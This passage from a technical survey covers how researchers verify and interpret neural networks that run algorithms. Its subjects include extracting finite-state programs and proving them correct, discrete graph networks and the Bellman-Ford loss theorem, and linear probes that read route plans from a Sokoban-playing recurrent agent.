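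NC may also be the wrong way to separate what these networks can learn from what they can't. On a chain of 1,000 nodes, breadth-first search needs 999 rounds if it proceeds layer by layer, as these networks do. The fast parallel methods need far fewer because they join short routes into longer ones. The random graphs in CLRS-30 are so shallow that this difference hardly matters. The results would fit equally well with the simpler claim that networks learn procedures that finish in few steps.

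### Matching every training step is not enough

In *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough*, Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi (2026) found breadth-first search networks that fit the hints about the algorithm's steps perfectly and still fail. In their main network, each node carries a hidden state from step to step, along with a record of whether the search has reached it. The network also receives each node's number of neighbours, divided by eight.

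Six of the 23 trained networks failed when tested on graphs that are both deep and dense, such as a chain of 64 groups of 16 nodes, with every node in a group joined to all the others. All six had reproduced every hint at every step on all 6,000 training graphs. On the chains, they followed the algorithm for a while, then marked nodes as reached before the search had got to them. One was exact until step 16, and by step 17 it had marked the whole graph as reached.

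Two interventions located the fault. Resetting the hidden states to zero every four steps, while keeping the record of reached nodes, repaired five of the six networks. Fixing the neighbour input at a typical value repaired all six. In these networks, the hidden state drifts towards "reached", and faster when a node has unusually many neighbours. One network made its first false declaration after 48 steps with the neighbour input set to 1.6 everywhere, and after 2 steps with it set to 3.0. Training did not prevent this because 99% of the training graphs were at most five steps deep and only 0.4% of their nodes had a neighbour input of 1.5 or more.

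Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi also found early declarations in some training runs of two standard benchmark networks, including PGN, which do not receive the number of neighbours. These declarations began at nearly the same step on sparse and dense graphs, and their cause is unknown.

A network can therefore match an algorithm perfectly on the training graphs while using a mechanism that the algorithm does not contain, so it is worth measuring the match on deep and unusual graphs too. The experiment also shows that an examiner can sometimes find the cause of a failure without identifying a circuit, if the network's state is separated clearly enough to reset one part and keep another.

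### Why one circuit was clean

A network studied by He and colleagues runs Bellman-Ford almost exactly as textbooks describe it, while Saldyt and Kambhampati found that trained networks mostly don't follow the textbook steps. The results are compatible because the networks differ in nearly every respect. The first network adds edge lengths to messages, takes a minimum and runs only two rounds. It was trained on a few hand-picked graphs, with a penalty on every weight. Nerem and colleagues have proved that a network of this kind must implement Bellman-Ford if its training loss, including a penalty on the number of nonzero weights, is close enough to the minimum.

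Some of the experiments change one or two of these conditions. Nerem and colleagues trained the same architecture with and without the penalty, and the results show that a matching architecture was not enough by itself. The test loss was 0.006 with the penalty and 0.288 without it, and only the penalised weights came close to a clean Bellman-Ford step. The researchers then applied each network three times in a row, to run six rounds instead of two. On graphs with 1,000 nodes, the penalised network's error rose only slightly, from 0.0035 for a single pass to 0.0041 for three, while the other network's error rose from 0.0183 to 0.0951.

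The seven-task network suggests that a penalty is not enough either. He and colleagues also trained this network with a penalty, but its architecture matches the algorithms less closely, and the result is neither sparse nor accurate. This comparison is less controlled, since the network also had to learn seven tasks from different training data.

A developer who wants a readable network can choose the architecture and the penalty before training starts, but an examiner usually receives the network already trained. The examiner could train it further with the penalty until a small circuit appears, but that circuit would describe the new network, and the original might have worked differently.

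## Step four: extract a discrete program and prove it correct

The ten-connection circuit that He and colleagues found for Bellman-Ford has a low test loss, but only a proof could show that it works on all graphs. Ordinary networks are difficult to prove correct because small errors in many numbers can interact over many steps. Most successful proofs are for networks that behave like conventional programs, with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them.

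### What a proof has to cover

Checking every input can verify a tiny network, but it soon becomes impractical for larger problems. There are about $10^{40}$ pairs of 20-digit numbers, and even a complete check of those would not cover 21-digit numbers. A proof for all sizes usually works by induction, showing that the first step is right and that each later step is right if the previous ones were.

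Extraction turns a trained network into a finite table of states and transitions, which is much easier to reason about. But a proof about the table covers the network only if the table reproduces the network's behavior exactly. The network's numbers may differ slightly from the table's at every step, so the two could give the same outputs for a million steps and then diverge.

Many of these systems leave part of the work to ordinary program code, which may add numbers, move pointers or decide when to stop. The proofs assume that this code is correct, so it matters how much of the task the network performs itself.

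### Recursion leaves a finite number of cases

In *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion*, Cai, Shin and Song (2017) gave what were, to their knowledge, the first proofs that a learned neural program works on every valid input. They used the Neural Programmer-Interpreter, an existing design in which an LSTM controller runs a set of small named programs. At each step, the controller receives the current program and a small part of a workspace, such as the digits under four pointers. It then calls another program or returns to the program that called the current one. Ordinary code carries out basic operations like writing a digit. The network trains on complete execution traces, including every call.

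Each call starts the controller with a hidden state of zero, while a stack keeps the caller's state until the call returns. In the original traces for addition, a program called ADD looped through all the columns in a single call, so the hidden state carried over from column to column and its behaviour on long numbers was hard to predict. Cai and colleagues changed the traces so that ADD adds one column, moves the pointers left and then calls itself to add the rest. As a result, the controller's hidden state can no longer depend on how many columns came before.

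With this change, a call to ADD has a fixed number of steps, however long the numbers are. Only finitely many sequences of observations can occur within a call. If $V$ is the set of these sequences for all the programs, the examiner has to show that

$$M(i) = P(i) \quad \text{for every } i \in V,$$

where $M(i)$ is the network's next step after sequence $i$ and $P(i)$ is the correct program's next step. To construct $V$, Cai and colleagues followed the correct program and worked out which observations could arise after each operation. They then assembled a set of problems that together produce every sequence in $V$, and ran the trained network on them.

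Addition required 20,181 problems, about as many as one would expect, because two adjacent columns contain four digits, which gives 10,000 combinations, and a possible incoming carry doubles that to 20,000. Quicksort needed only one array of ten numbers. Topological sort, which orders the nodes of a graph so that every edge points forwards, needed 73 graphs. This case is the closest to search, because the program is a variant of depth-first search. The controller receives only the colours of two nodes, which record how far the search has dealt with them, and whether the stack is empty. It does not receive the size of the graph. There are therefore at most $4 \times 4 \times 2 = 32$ input combinations, most of which cannot occur at any given point.

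Recursion also improved test results on sorting. After training on four traces of quicksort, each on five numbers, the version with loops sorted every test array of up to 7 numbers, but only 30% of those with 20 and none with 70. The recursive version sorted them all. On addition, both versions were right on every test, with up to 5,000 digits, but only the recursive version was proved correct.

Small design choices determined whether a proof was practical. In the original bubble sort, the controller received the two numbers it was comparing, which made $V$ very large. Cai and colleagues replaced the numbers with a signal indicating whether they are in order. Their earlier version of quicksort generalized just as well in tests, but it had no operation for moving one pointer directly to another, and the extra steps made the cases hard to enumerate.

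These proofs apply to the trained network itself. Every call starts from the same hidden state, so the network will respond to a given sequence of observations in a real problem exactly as it did in the check. However, the method requires traces that mark where the network should call itself. It also needs a manageable number of possible observations, and Cai and colleagues point out that it would not work for inputs such as handwritten digits.

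### Graph networks with a finite set of states

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova made similar proofs possible for graph networks by restricting what a node can store and receive. At the end of each step, their network scores a fixed list of possible states for each node and each edge, and keeps only the state with the highest score. A small error in the scores has no effect unless it changes which state scores highest. During training, the choice starts soft and gradually sharpens, so gradient descent can still adjust the weights.

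Each node also receives a message from just one neighbour, a restriction called hard attention. If the network averaged messages instead, a node with 100 neighbours, each in one of two states, could receive 101 different mixtures, and a larger graph would allow more. With a single message, the number of cases is the same for every graph.

Road lengths do not fit into a finite list of states, so the network handles them separately. For each node, program code marks the incoming edge with the smallest or largest number, and the mark raises that edge's attention score. The discrete states also control a unit that can increase a number by one, keep it, or move it between a node and an edge. On the four-place map, the network can signal the unit to add a's distance of 1 to the length of the road from a to b, which is 2. The unit computes 1 + 2 = 3, and the network can then signal it to give b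 this value. Addition is built into the unit, so the network only has to learn when to use it.

An examiner can now list every possible update. A node's next state depends on its current state and the message it receives, and the message depends on the states of the sender and the edge. With two node states and two edge states, which are enough for breadth-first search, there are at most $2 \times 2 \times 2 = 8$ cases for a node. Edges also have a finite list of cases. The examiner runs the network on each case and compares its output with the algorithm's.

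The attention scores need a separate check, because a network might learn to ignore the mark on the best edge. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova confirmed that the mark raises the score for every combination of states, so the network uses the numbers to break ties between edges in equally preferred states. They also checked the state transitions by hand. Together, these checks show that the trained networks follow their algorithms step by step on graphs of any size.

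The networks trained on graphs with at most 16 nodes and scored perfectly on test graphs with up to 1,600, which is consistent with the proofs. They did so on all six SALSA-CLRS tasks, including depth-first search, on which PGN solved no graphs with 80 or more nodes. When Rodionov and Prokhorenkova removed the step that forces states to be discrete, the network did no better than older networks.

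However, the proof covers only the updates and not the decision to stop, because they ran each network for exactly as many steps as the real algorithm would take. The restrictions also rule out some algorithms, at least in their usual form, because a node can't combine messages from several neighbours in one step. Each new training run also needs a new check, since training isn't guaranteed to find the right transitions.

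### Discrete states without hints

The six networks were trained on hints. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova also tried training discrete networks without hints, on breadth-first search only. They varied the number of states, the size of the training graphs and the training schedule, but no network got a perfect score, even on the validation data.

The best networks were still readable. A network with $k$ node states tended to use them to label distance from the source, with one state for each layer of the search. Most of its correct answers were in the first $k$ layers. Beyond those layers, it had no labels left, and its updates no longer resembled breadth-first search. On a chain of 1,000 nodes, a network with ten states would have labels for only about 1% of the nodes.

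Real breadth-first search doesn't need a label for each layer, because it only has to record whether it has reached each node. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova therefore suggest looking for networks that solve the validation problems perfectly with as few states as possible. They argue that if a network with just two node states and two edge states gets a perfect score on sufficiently varied validation graphs, it must work on all graphs. They have not trained such a network without hints. Discrete states let researchers see what these networks had learned, but did not lead training to the right algorithm.

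### A training loss that guarantees Bellman-Ford

Nerem and colleagues instead prove that any network of a certain design must implement Bellman-Ford if its training loss is low enough, so nobody has to check each network individually.

The idea is easiest to see in a network with five parameters that performs a single round. It uses ReLU, so on any of the training graphs its output is one of four linear functions of the input. Eight training graphs, each a path of one or two edges, are enough to determine the parameters closely. If the network is within $\epsilon/20$ of the correct value at every node of these graphs, its error on any other graph is at most $\epsilon$ times the correct value, plus $\epsilon$.

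A larger network could fit a few small graphs in many wrong ways. Nerem and colleagues exclude these by adding a penalty $\eta$ to the loss for every weight that is not zero. The network has $L$ layers, has to perform $K$ rounds of Bellman-Ford, with $K \le L$, and computes its messages and updates with small networks of $m$ layers each. It combines messages by taking their minimum. The training set has to contain a specified family of small graphs, and $M$ is the number of nodes in it that the source can reach. If the loss is within $\epsilon$ of the lowest possible value, and

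$$0 < \epsilon < \eta < \frac{1}{2M(mL + mK + K)},$$

then the network's output $h$ at every node of every permitted graph satisfies

$$(1 - M\epsilon)\,d \le h \le (1 + M\epsilon)\,d,$$

where $d$ is the value that Bellman-Ford has after $K$ rounds. The permitted graphs can have any number of nodes, but their edge lengths can't be negative and must add up to less than the number that stands for "no route".

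The proof depends on counting weights. A network can implement Bellman-Ford with $mL + mK + K$ nonzero weights, or ten for two rounds in a two-layer network with $m = 2$, and the training graphs are chosen so that no accurate network can have fewer. One unnecessary weight would add $\eta$ to the loss, but the loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum and $\epsilon$ is smaller than $\eta$, so the network has no unnecessary weights. The remaining weights can do little more than rescale distances and edge lengths, and the training graphs force those scales to be nearly right.

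Suppose the training set has 50 reachable nodes and the smallest possible number of weights is ten. Then $\eta$ has to be below 0.001. A network whose loss is within 0.0001 of the minimum would compute distances within 0.5% of the correct values, on graphs of any size.

This theorem is about the network itself, so no program has to be extracted. It is also practical to apply, because the lowest possible loss, which is usually unknown for a neural network, can be calculated exactly here. Anyone can then measure the network's loss on the small training set and check whether it is close enough to that minimum.

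But the guarantee is only approximate. A network that is off by 0.5% may rank a slightly longer route above the shortest one, and the possible error grows if the network runs repeatedly. After 100 passes, the theorem would only guarantee that distances are at most $1.005^{100} \approx 1.65$ times the right values. In the experiments, the error hardly grew over three passes, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

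The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training will reach such a low loss. The number of nonzero weights changes in jumps, so gradient descent can't reduce it directly. Nerem and colleagues instead penalized the size of the weights during training, and report that the result met the theorem's conditions. For another network, an examiner might first have to set the smallest weights to exactly zero, and the theorem would then apply to the pruned network.

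### A controller on an unlimited grid

In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) combine a small controller with an explicit memory of unlimited size. The memory is a two-dimensional grid with one symbol in each cell. At each step, the controller reads the symbol in its current cell, writes a symbol there, and either moves to a neighbouring cell or stops. An observer can read everything on the grid, so only the controller's hidden state needs interpretation.

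The main version of the controller is very simple. It has a separate matrix $A_x$ for each symbol $x$, and updates its hidden state $h$ by

$$h \leftarrow A_x h.$$

Two more matrices for each symbol turn the old hidden state into scores for what to write and where to move, and the controller takes the action with the highest score. If $h$ always had a single entry of 1 and zeros elsewhere, and the matrices only moved that 1 between entries, the controller would be an ordinary finite-state machine. Training starts from simple fixed values and usually ends with messier ones.

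The controller learns from traces of a hand-written expert program solving problems on the grid. The traces record every symbol the expert reads or writes and every move it makes, but not its internal state. They provide less information than Cai and colleagues supplied, because they don't divide the procedure into named programs or show where it should call itself, but far more than the final answer alone.

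For decimal addition, the controllers trained on 250 traces with numbers of at most 3 digits. Several then added 5,000-digit numbers, the largest size tested, without a wrong action. The tests included numbers made of one repeated digit. Adding two rows of 5,000 nines, for example, takes 50,070,010 steps and requires the kind of long carry on which the Neural GPU had failed. For multiplication, training on numbers of at most 5 digits was enough to multiply 1,000-digit numbers. However, success depended on the training schedule, and many other runs failed at much smaller sizes.

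Papazov and colleagues also trained a controller to simulate Turing machines, simple machines that can in principle carry out any computation. The grid contains a description of the machine and its input, and the controller has to follow the description. The controller has 4,335 parameters and was trained on 75 traces from five machines, with inputs of at most 5 symbols. It learned to simulate those machines and five new ones on inputs of 500 symbols. The longest test run took more than 15 million steps.

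### Two ways to extract the program

A controller on a real computer has finitely many states because its numbers have limited precision. But the controller for binary addition stores its hidden state in 11 numbers of 32 bits each, which allows about $10^{106}$ states. That is too many to list, so Papazov and colleagues extract a smaller machine in one of two ways.

Metric extraction runs the controller on sample problems and records its hidden states. It links states that are closer than some threshold and treats each connected group as a single state of the new machine. If the same symbol leads from one group to several others, it merges those groups. If two hidden states in a group lead to different actions on the same symbol, the groups are too coarse, so it halves the threshold and starts again. Finally, it merges groups that behave identically. The method uses no information about the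 expert's internal states.

The other method needs a version of the controller in which every column of every matrix is a set of probabilities. After normal training, Papazov and colleagues add a penalty of $1 - \sum_i p_i^2$ for each column and gradually increase its weight. The penalty is 0.5 for a column with two entries of 0.5, 0.18 for entries of 0.9 and 0.1, and zero when one entry is 1. This pushes each column towards a single choice, and taking the largest entry in each column then gives the machine's transitions directly. This version is harder to train, and they couldn't get it to fit even small training sets for decimal arithmetic.

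The extracted machines tend to have more states than the expert programs. For binary addition, the expert program has 11 states, while the two methods gave machines with 22 and 17. The controllers had learned the same procedure but organised it differently, so comparing an extracted table with the expert's entry by entry would not show that they are equivalent.

### Eight proofs by induction

To prove that an extracted machine always acts like the expert, Papazov and colleagues divide the expert's run into phases, such as looking for the plus sign or carrying a digit back to a marker. For each phase, they list the states the extracted machine may be in and check every symbol that can occur. The extracted machine must write the same symbol and make the same move as the expert, then end up in a state listed for the next phase. If this holds in every case, it follows by induction that the machines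 agree at every step, however long the run.

| Task | Extraction | States | Cases to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | metric | 22 | 50 |
| Binary addition | probabilities | 17 | 52 |
| Binary multiplication | metric | 61 | 130 |
| Binary multiplication | probabilities | 52 | 201 |
| Decimal addition | metric | 52 | 266 |
| Decimal multiplication | metric | 182 | 1,509 |
| Turing machine simulation | metric | 44 | 160 |
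| Turing machine simulation | probabilities | 28 | 162 |

A computer checks the individual cases. The rest of the proof has to show that the list of cases is complete for inputs of every length, which takes a mathematical argument about the grid. For binary addition, the argument rests on a running total. After the expert has processed $k$ digits of the second number, the grid holds

$$C_k = A + \sum_{j<k} b_j 2^j,$$

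where $A$ is the first number and $b_0$ is the last digit of the second. For 101 + 11, or 5 + 3 in decimal, the total goes from 5 to 6 to 8. The proof shows that each round preserves this relation and leaves the marker and the remaining digits where the next round needs them. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote the proofs, and Papazov and colleagues verified them.

The proofs for the simulator cover every correctly encoded Turing machine with a binary input, not just the ten in the tests. They also revealed that the simulator from metric extraction can't take its first step when the input is empty, because it has no transition for a blank cell at the start. The theorem therefore excludes empty inputs for that simulator. The other extracted simulator has this transition.

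A correct simulator does not guarantee that the program on the grid is correct. If someone wrote a faulty route planner as a Turing machine, the controller would reproduce its faults exactly.

### Why testing short inputs is not enough

Papazov and colleagues prove that no algorithm can calculate, for every pair of controllers, how long the test inputs need to be to establish whether the two always agree. With such a length, an examiner could conclude that two controllers always agree if they agreed on every input up to that length.

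The proof relies on the fact that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it eventually stops (the halting problem). For any program, one can construct two controllers that simulate it for as many steps as their input has symbols. The controllers act identically unless the program stops within that many steps, in which case their final actions differ. If the program never stops, they agree on every input. If it stops after a million steps, they differ on inputs with at least a million symbols and agree on shorter ones. An algorithm that calculated a sufficient test length would therefore solve the halting problem, because testing the controllers on every input up to that length would show whether they ever differ, and so whether the program stops.

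The result rules out a general method for choosing a test length, but it does not rule out proofs for specific controllers, such as the eight induction proofs.

Short tests can also miss errors in much simpler controllers. Papazov and colleagues constructed an impostor for binary addition by adding three states to the expert's 11. The extra states count the digits of the first number, and the impostor stops when it reaches a fourth. It matches the expert on all 196 pairs of numbers with at most three digits, including every intermediate action, so training on every problem of that size could not rule it out. Given 1111 + 1, it stops on the fourth digit without completing the sum. A similar impostor for multiplication has 38 states and fails when the first number has six digits.

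Most of the trained controllers that were large enough to represent these impostors still learned a rule that worked up to the largest size tested. In the experiments with probabilities, this was true of five of the six larger configurations for each task. Gradient descent seems biased toward the general rule here, but nobody has explained why, so an examiner can't use this bias in place of a proof.

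### From the extracted program back to the network

The eight proofs apply to the extracted machines. To extend them to the original controllers, Papazov and colleagues need an assumption for each extraction method, and they support these assumptions with experiments rather than proofs.

Metric extraction relies on the assumption that no further run would change the extracted machine. When sample runs were added one at a time, the machine for binary addition last changed at the fourth of 100 runs, while the one for decimal multiplication kept changing until run 1,870 of 2,000. The evidence for the multiplication machine is therefore much weaker, because only the last 130 runs left it unchanged.

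For the version with probabilities, they assume that the hidden state always stays close to the single state that the extracted machine is in. The permitted distance depends on the margin between the score of the right action and that of its nearest rival. If the margin is $\mu$, the distance is at most $\varepsilon$, and rounding changes each score by at most $\rho$, the controller always picks the right action when

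$$\mu > \varepsilon + 2\rho.$$

The final training stage brought the largest entry in every column of the arithmetic controllers to within about $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$ of 1. That sounds close enough, but these controllers run for a very long time. If each of 50 million steps moved that much weight away from the right state, and none ever returned, only

$$(1 - 1.2 \times 10^{-7})^{50{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.25\%$$

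of the weight would be left there. In practice, several controllers of this type completed runs of that length even without the final training stage, so the leaks evidently don't add up in this way. But a proof would have to show why, for runs of any length. The discrete graph networks avoid the problem because they choose a single state after every step, which removes small errors before they can accumulate.

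### Programs written straight into the weights

Extraction is unnecessary if the designer writes the program into the network in the first place. Leon (2026), in *Modular Neural Computer*, builds networks whose weights come from a design rather than from training. A controller chooses which memory cells to read and write, and switches on one of several small modules at each step. For example, one module finds the smaller of two numbers from the identity

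$$\min(x, y) = \frac{x + y - |x - y|}{2}.$$

The network finds the smallest number in an array by repeating this step along it. The correctness proof is the usual induction for such a loop, showing that after step $i$ the memory holds the minimum of the first $i$ numbers. The network works for arrays of any length that fits in memory. Leon also trained a DNC on this task, and it learned to handle short arrays but was unreliable on much longer ones.

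Leon's most relevant example is A*, a search algorithm that always continues from the candidate with the lowest sum of cost so far and estimated remaining cost. Each candidate has its own record in memory, with its cost, the candidate it came from, and whether it is still waiting to be explored, so an observer can follow the whole search tree without a probe. On a graph with seven nodes, the network finds the route with the lowest cost, which is 8.

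However, the weights of the A* network only work for that graph, because Leon compiled them from a list of all the states that the search can reach on this one problem. Saldyt and Kambhampati's compiled Bellman-Ford network is more general, because its weights work for any graph. Neither result is evidence about what networks learn, but both show that a neural network can run a search in a form that people can read and verify, so the difficulty lies in getting training to produce such a network.

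### Limits on verifying graph networks in general

All of these proofs rely on special features of the network. In *Fundamental Limits in Formal Verification of Message-Passing Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) show that no general tool could automatically verify every graph network of one important kind. These networks add up the messages from neighbours, then add up the final states of all nodes to produce one answer for the whole graph. No algorithm can take any such network and always determine whether some graph leads to a given kind of output, such as a forbidden one. The result holds when the graphs can be of any size and their nodes can have enough neighbours and sufficiently detailed labels.

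The proof encodes a puzzle about matching strings of symbols. A graph can represent a proposed solution, and the network can check it, so a general verifier could also determine whether any instance of the puzzle has a solution, which no algorithm can do.

Verification is possible for networks that give an answer for a single node, if the number of neighbours each node can have is limited. In a network with two rounds, information reaches a node from at most two steps away. If no node has more than three neighbours, the area within two steps contains at most $1 + 3 + 6 = 10$ nodes, however large the whole graph is. A verifier only has to consider the possible areas of up to that size. But the area grows with the number of rounds, so this does not help with a network that runs more rounds on larger graphs, as a complete shortest-path search has to.

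Sälzer and Lange left the cases between these two results open. Their impossibility result doesn't conflict with the proofs for discrete graph networks or for Bellman-Ford. Those proofs concern particular designs, and neither sums messages the way Sälzer and Lange assume.

### Proofs that need a known algorithm

Every proof about a trained network in this section compares the network with a known algorithm. Cai and colleagues had the correct program, Nerem and colleagues had Bellman-Ford, and Papazov and colleagues wrote the experts themselves. Some of these algorithms are real searches, so a proof can certify that a network searches. But in each case the researchers had chosen the algorithm and designed the training around it.

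In principle, an examiner could certify an unknown procedure by its results instead of its steps. For shortest paths, the proof would have to show that the final distances are always right, whatever method the network uses. Metric extraction could supply the program for such a proof, since it doesn't require the expert's states. But in practice, knowing the algorithm helps even with metric extraction. For decimal multiplication, 1,645 of the 2,000 sample problems were chosen to cover the steps of the expert's procedure, and without the expert an examiner would not know which problems to choose.

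The closest exception may be a system that Pierrot and colleagues built in 2019, which Papazov and colleagues describe. It learned by reinforcement learning and tree search instead of copying complete traces, and an induction argument shows that agents meeting certain conditions can solve the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with any number of discs. But its designers supplied a hierarchy of programs and the conditions each program had to satisfy before and after it ran. The discrete networks that Rodionov and Prokhorenkova trained without hints were less constrained in what procedure they could learn, but the procedure they learned ran out of labels.

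## Step five: look for plans in recurrent networks without a separate memory

The networks with correctness proofs all ran algorithms that researchers had chosen. An agent trained only on rewards has no such algorithm to compare it with, so an examiner first has to find out whether it plans at all. The best-studied agent of this kind, the DRC, has no separate memory, but its hidden state is laid out like the board of the game it plays, which puts it somewhere between a graph network and a transformer.

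### Sokoban and the DRC

In Sokoban, the player walks around a small walled grid and must push four boxes onto four targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable long before the player runs out of moves.

The DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM) has three layers, each an LSTM adapted to a grid. Like any LSTM, a layer has a cell state, which stores information from one step to the next, and an output state, which it computes from the cell state and passes on. Each state has 32 channels, and each channel is a grid with one number for each square of the board. To update a square, a layer combines the numbers on that square with those on the eight squares around it, using the same weights everywhere. All three layers run three times before each move, and each run is called a "tick". Every square also receives a summary of the whole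 board. Apart from this summary, the DRC is much like a graph network whose graph is the board. It stores information in the cell states of its recurrent layers, whereas a DNC has a separate memory matrix.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues introduced the agent in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019). "Model-free" means that it has no built-in model of the game and no search routine, unlike the Sokoban network of Tanneberg and colleagues, which had ready-made modules for moves and goal checks. It learns from rewards alone. Guez and colleagues found that it solves more levels if it has to stand still for a few steps before its first move. In a replication by Taufeeque and colleagues, six of these "thinking steps" raised the success rate on medium-difficulty levels by a net 4.7 percentage points. The agent solved 6.9% of the levels only with the extra steps, and 2.2% only without them.

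Working better with more time looks like planning, but a heuristic that depends on distant parts of the board would also improve, because information mostly moves from square to square and takes time to arrive.

### Probe each square for future moves

Before looking for a plan inside the network, Bush and colleagues had to guess what form it might take. For each square, they asked from which direction the agent would next step onto it and in which direction the agent would next push a box off it. Each answer is one of four directions or "never". They got the correct answers by letting the agent finish the level and recording what it did.

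They then trained linear probes to predict each square's answer from the 32 numbers that one layer's cell state holds for that square. The answer for most squares is "never", so a probe that always predicted "never" would have high accuracy. They used the F1 score instead, $2PR/(P+R)$. For a given direction, $P$ is the share of the probe's predictions that are right, and $R$ is the share of squares with that answer that it finds. The table gives scores for the second layer, averaged over the four directions. The control probes received the raw board instead of the network's state.

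| Predicted quantity | Input to the probe | Network's state | Raw board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's next approach | one square | 0.82 | 0.06 |
| Agent's next approach | 3 × 3 squares | 0.86 | 0.35 |
| Next push of a box | one square | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Next push of a box | 3 × 3 squares | 0.93 | 0.41 |

The control with one square is too easy to beat, because the contents of a single square reveal almost nothing about where a box will go. The 3 × 3 control is fairer, and the gap is still large. A probe for one square has only 160 parameters and can't solve a Sokoban level by itself, so the network must have worked out most of the answer. The network also stores the answer for each square at that square's position in its state, since adding the eight surrounding squares barely helps the probe.

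The probes decode a map of arrows, which is slightly less than a plan in the strict sense. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that the box arrows don't show the order in which the agent will move the boxes or the paths it will walk between them.

### Watch the arrows change

Bush and colleagues applied the probes after every tick and watched the map develop. Arrows spread forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, often in several places at once, and joined up in the middle. Sometimes the network replaced a finished route. In one level, the first route took a box down a short corridor, where the box would have cut the agent off from another box. A few ticks later, the arrows led that box along a longer route. In other levels, the arrows led two boxes to the same target until one got a new route.

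The researchers also changed levels during play. When a new wall blocked a planned route, the arrows moved around it. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the arrows switched to it in some levels but not in others. The researchers suspect that the agent treats some routes as finished and stops searching for better ones.

These are selected examples, mostly from handmade levels, and saying that the agent "evaluates" its routes takes some interpretation. One experiment measured how much thinking time the agent needed for corridors of different lengths. In each level, a box stands next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the first box onto the nearest target blocks the corridor and makes the level unsolvable. If a search must work back from the far end, longer corridors should need more thinking time. The agent solved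 at least half of the levels with 2-square corridors without any thinking steps, but needed three steps to solve at least half of those with 14-square corridors. Results for intermediate lengths fell between these, with roughly one more step needed for every four squares.

### Change the route

For the third stage, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the agent can reach the boxes by a short or a long path, and another 200 in which it can push a box along a short or a long route. The agent normally takes the short one. The probe has a vector of 32 weights for each answer, and adding that vector to a square's cell state should make the network represent that answer there. They intervened by adding the vector for "never" along the short route and the vector for an arrow at the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level the long way. As a control,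 they added random vectors of similar size.

| Layer | Agent's path: probe vectors | Random vectors | Box's route: probe vectors | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors worked surprisingly often on the agent's path, though some worked far better than others. Perhaps almost any strong disturbance on the short path can steer the agent away from it. The box results in layer 3 are the most convincing because random vectors hardly ever worked there.

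The agent also had little freedom in these tests, since the "never" signal was renewed at every step along the whole short route. A further experiment gives stronger evidence. On 200 corridor levels that the agent always failed without thinking time, adding an arrow that pointed into the corridor often led it to solve the level. The edit supplied the result that the missing computation would have produced. However, its effect depended on where it was made. In layer 2, an arrow on the box at the entrance did no better than a random vector.

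Taufeeque and colleagues tried a more precise edit on standard hard levels, which were not designed to make it work. They changed the represented direction on a single square and checked whether the next move followed. For boxes, it did in 49.3% of cases. The figure rose to 82.5% when they counted an edit as successful if at least one of the three other directions worked without obviously trapping the box. For the agent's own path, the figures were only 7.1% and 20.7%. These low figures seem to contradict the first table column above, but in those levels the agent had no box to push until it had chosen a path. When there are boxes to push, the box arrows apparently take priority.

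Once the edits stopped, the agent usually returned to a better route. An agent that only followed stored arrows would not recover this way, but Bellman-Ford does after someone sets a distance too high.

### Plans without recurrence

The DRC carries its state from one move to the next, but a network can form a plan without doing so. Bush and colleagues also tested a 24-block ResNet, which passes each board through its layers once and keeps nothing afterwards. Single-square probes for box pushes improved up to about the tenth block, and those for the agent's path up to about the sixteenth, so the network may plan the box pushes before the agent's path. Interventions worked best in the first block, although the probes were more accurate in later ones. In two of the four levels they show, the network had a successful plan by the tenth block.

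Taufeeque and colleagues also trained a smaller ResNet, and a probe that received all its layers could read the plan with an F1 score of 84.5%. The best single layer reached 63.9%, so different layers probably hold different parts of the plan. As expected, the plan did not improve from one move to the next, because the network computed it afresh each time. This ResNet solved 59.4% of medium-difficulty levels, compared with 76.6% for the DRC.

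Both ResNets keep the layout of the board through all of their blocks. Readability may therefore depend more on this layout than on recurrence.

### Pacing, and levels larger than the training levels

Using a probe on their DRC, Taufeeque and colleagues correctly predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. They left out the first five steps of each level, when the plan is still forming.

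They also explain why the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, which lowers its reward and achieves nothing on the board. Most of these circles begin in the first five steps. At the start of a circle, the plan is worse than at comparable moments elsewhere, with an F1 score of 51% against 68%, and it then improves faster, by 0.96 points per step against 0.60. Six forced thinking steps removed about three-quarters of the early circles. Taufeeque and colleagues then trained new agents that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. These agents replaced many of their circling steps with standing still, while the total time spent on the two stayed about the same. The agent evidently learned to give itself more time to plan. However, a probe for whether the agent is currently circling did poorly, so the agent may have no internal signal for what it is doing.

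The part of the DRC that chooses the move accepts only 10 × 10 boards, including the outer walls. To test larger levels, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced it with a simple readout of 135 parameters, which chose the same move as the original 77.9% of the time. On a public collection of levels made for people, the modified agent solved 221 of 486 levels that fit within the original size and 64 of 484 that were larger in both dimensions. The largest were three to four times the area of the training levels. Larger levels in such collections also tend to be harder in other ways, so the drop is not all due to size. In a test that isolates size, using a simple zig-zag level that can be extended indefinitely, the agent succeeded up to 15 × 15 and failed from 16 × 16 onwards, however long it could think.

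### How the network builds a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) explained that limit by analyzing the weights of the same DRC in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. They found that many plans can be read without a probe. Of the 96 channels in the network's three output states, 59 are what they call path channels. In a "push right" channel, for example, a high value on a square means that the agent will push a box on that square to the right. Many channels are shifted by a square or two relative to the board, so a reader has to correct for the shift first.

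The network builds routes with kernels, which are small tables of weights that determine how a square's neighbours affect it. For a "push right" channel in a single corridor, the update looks roughly like this:

$$r_x \leftarrow f(r_x + a\,r_{x-1} + b\,r_{x+1} + s_x)$$

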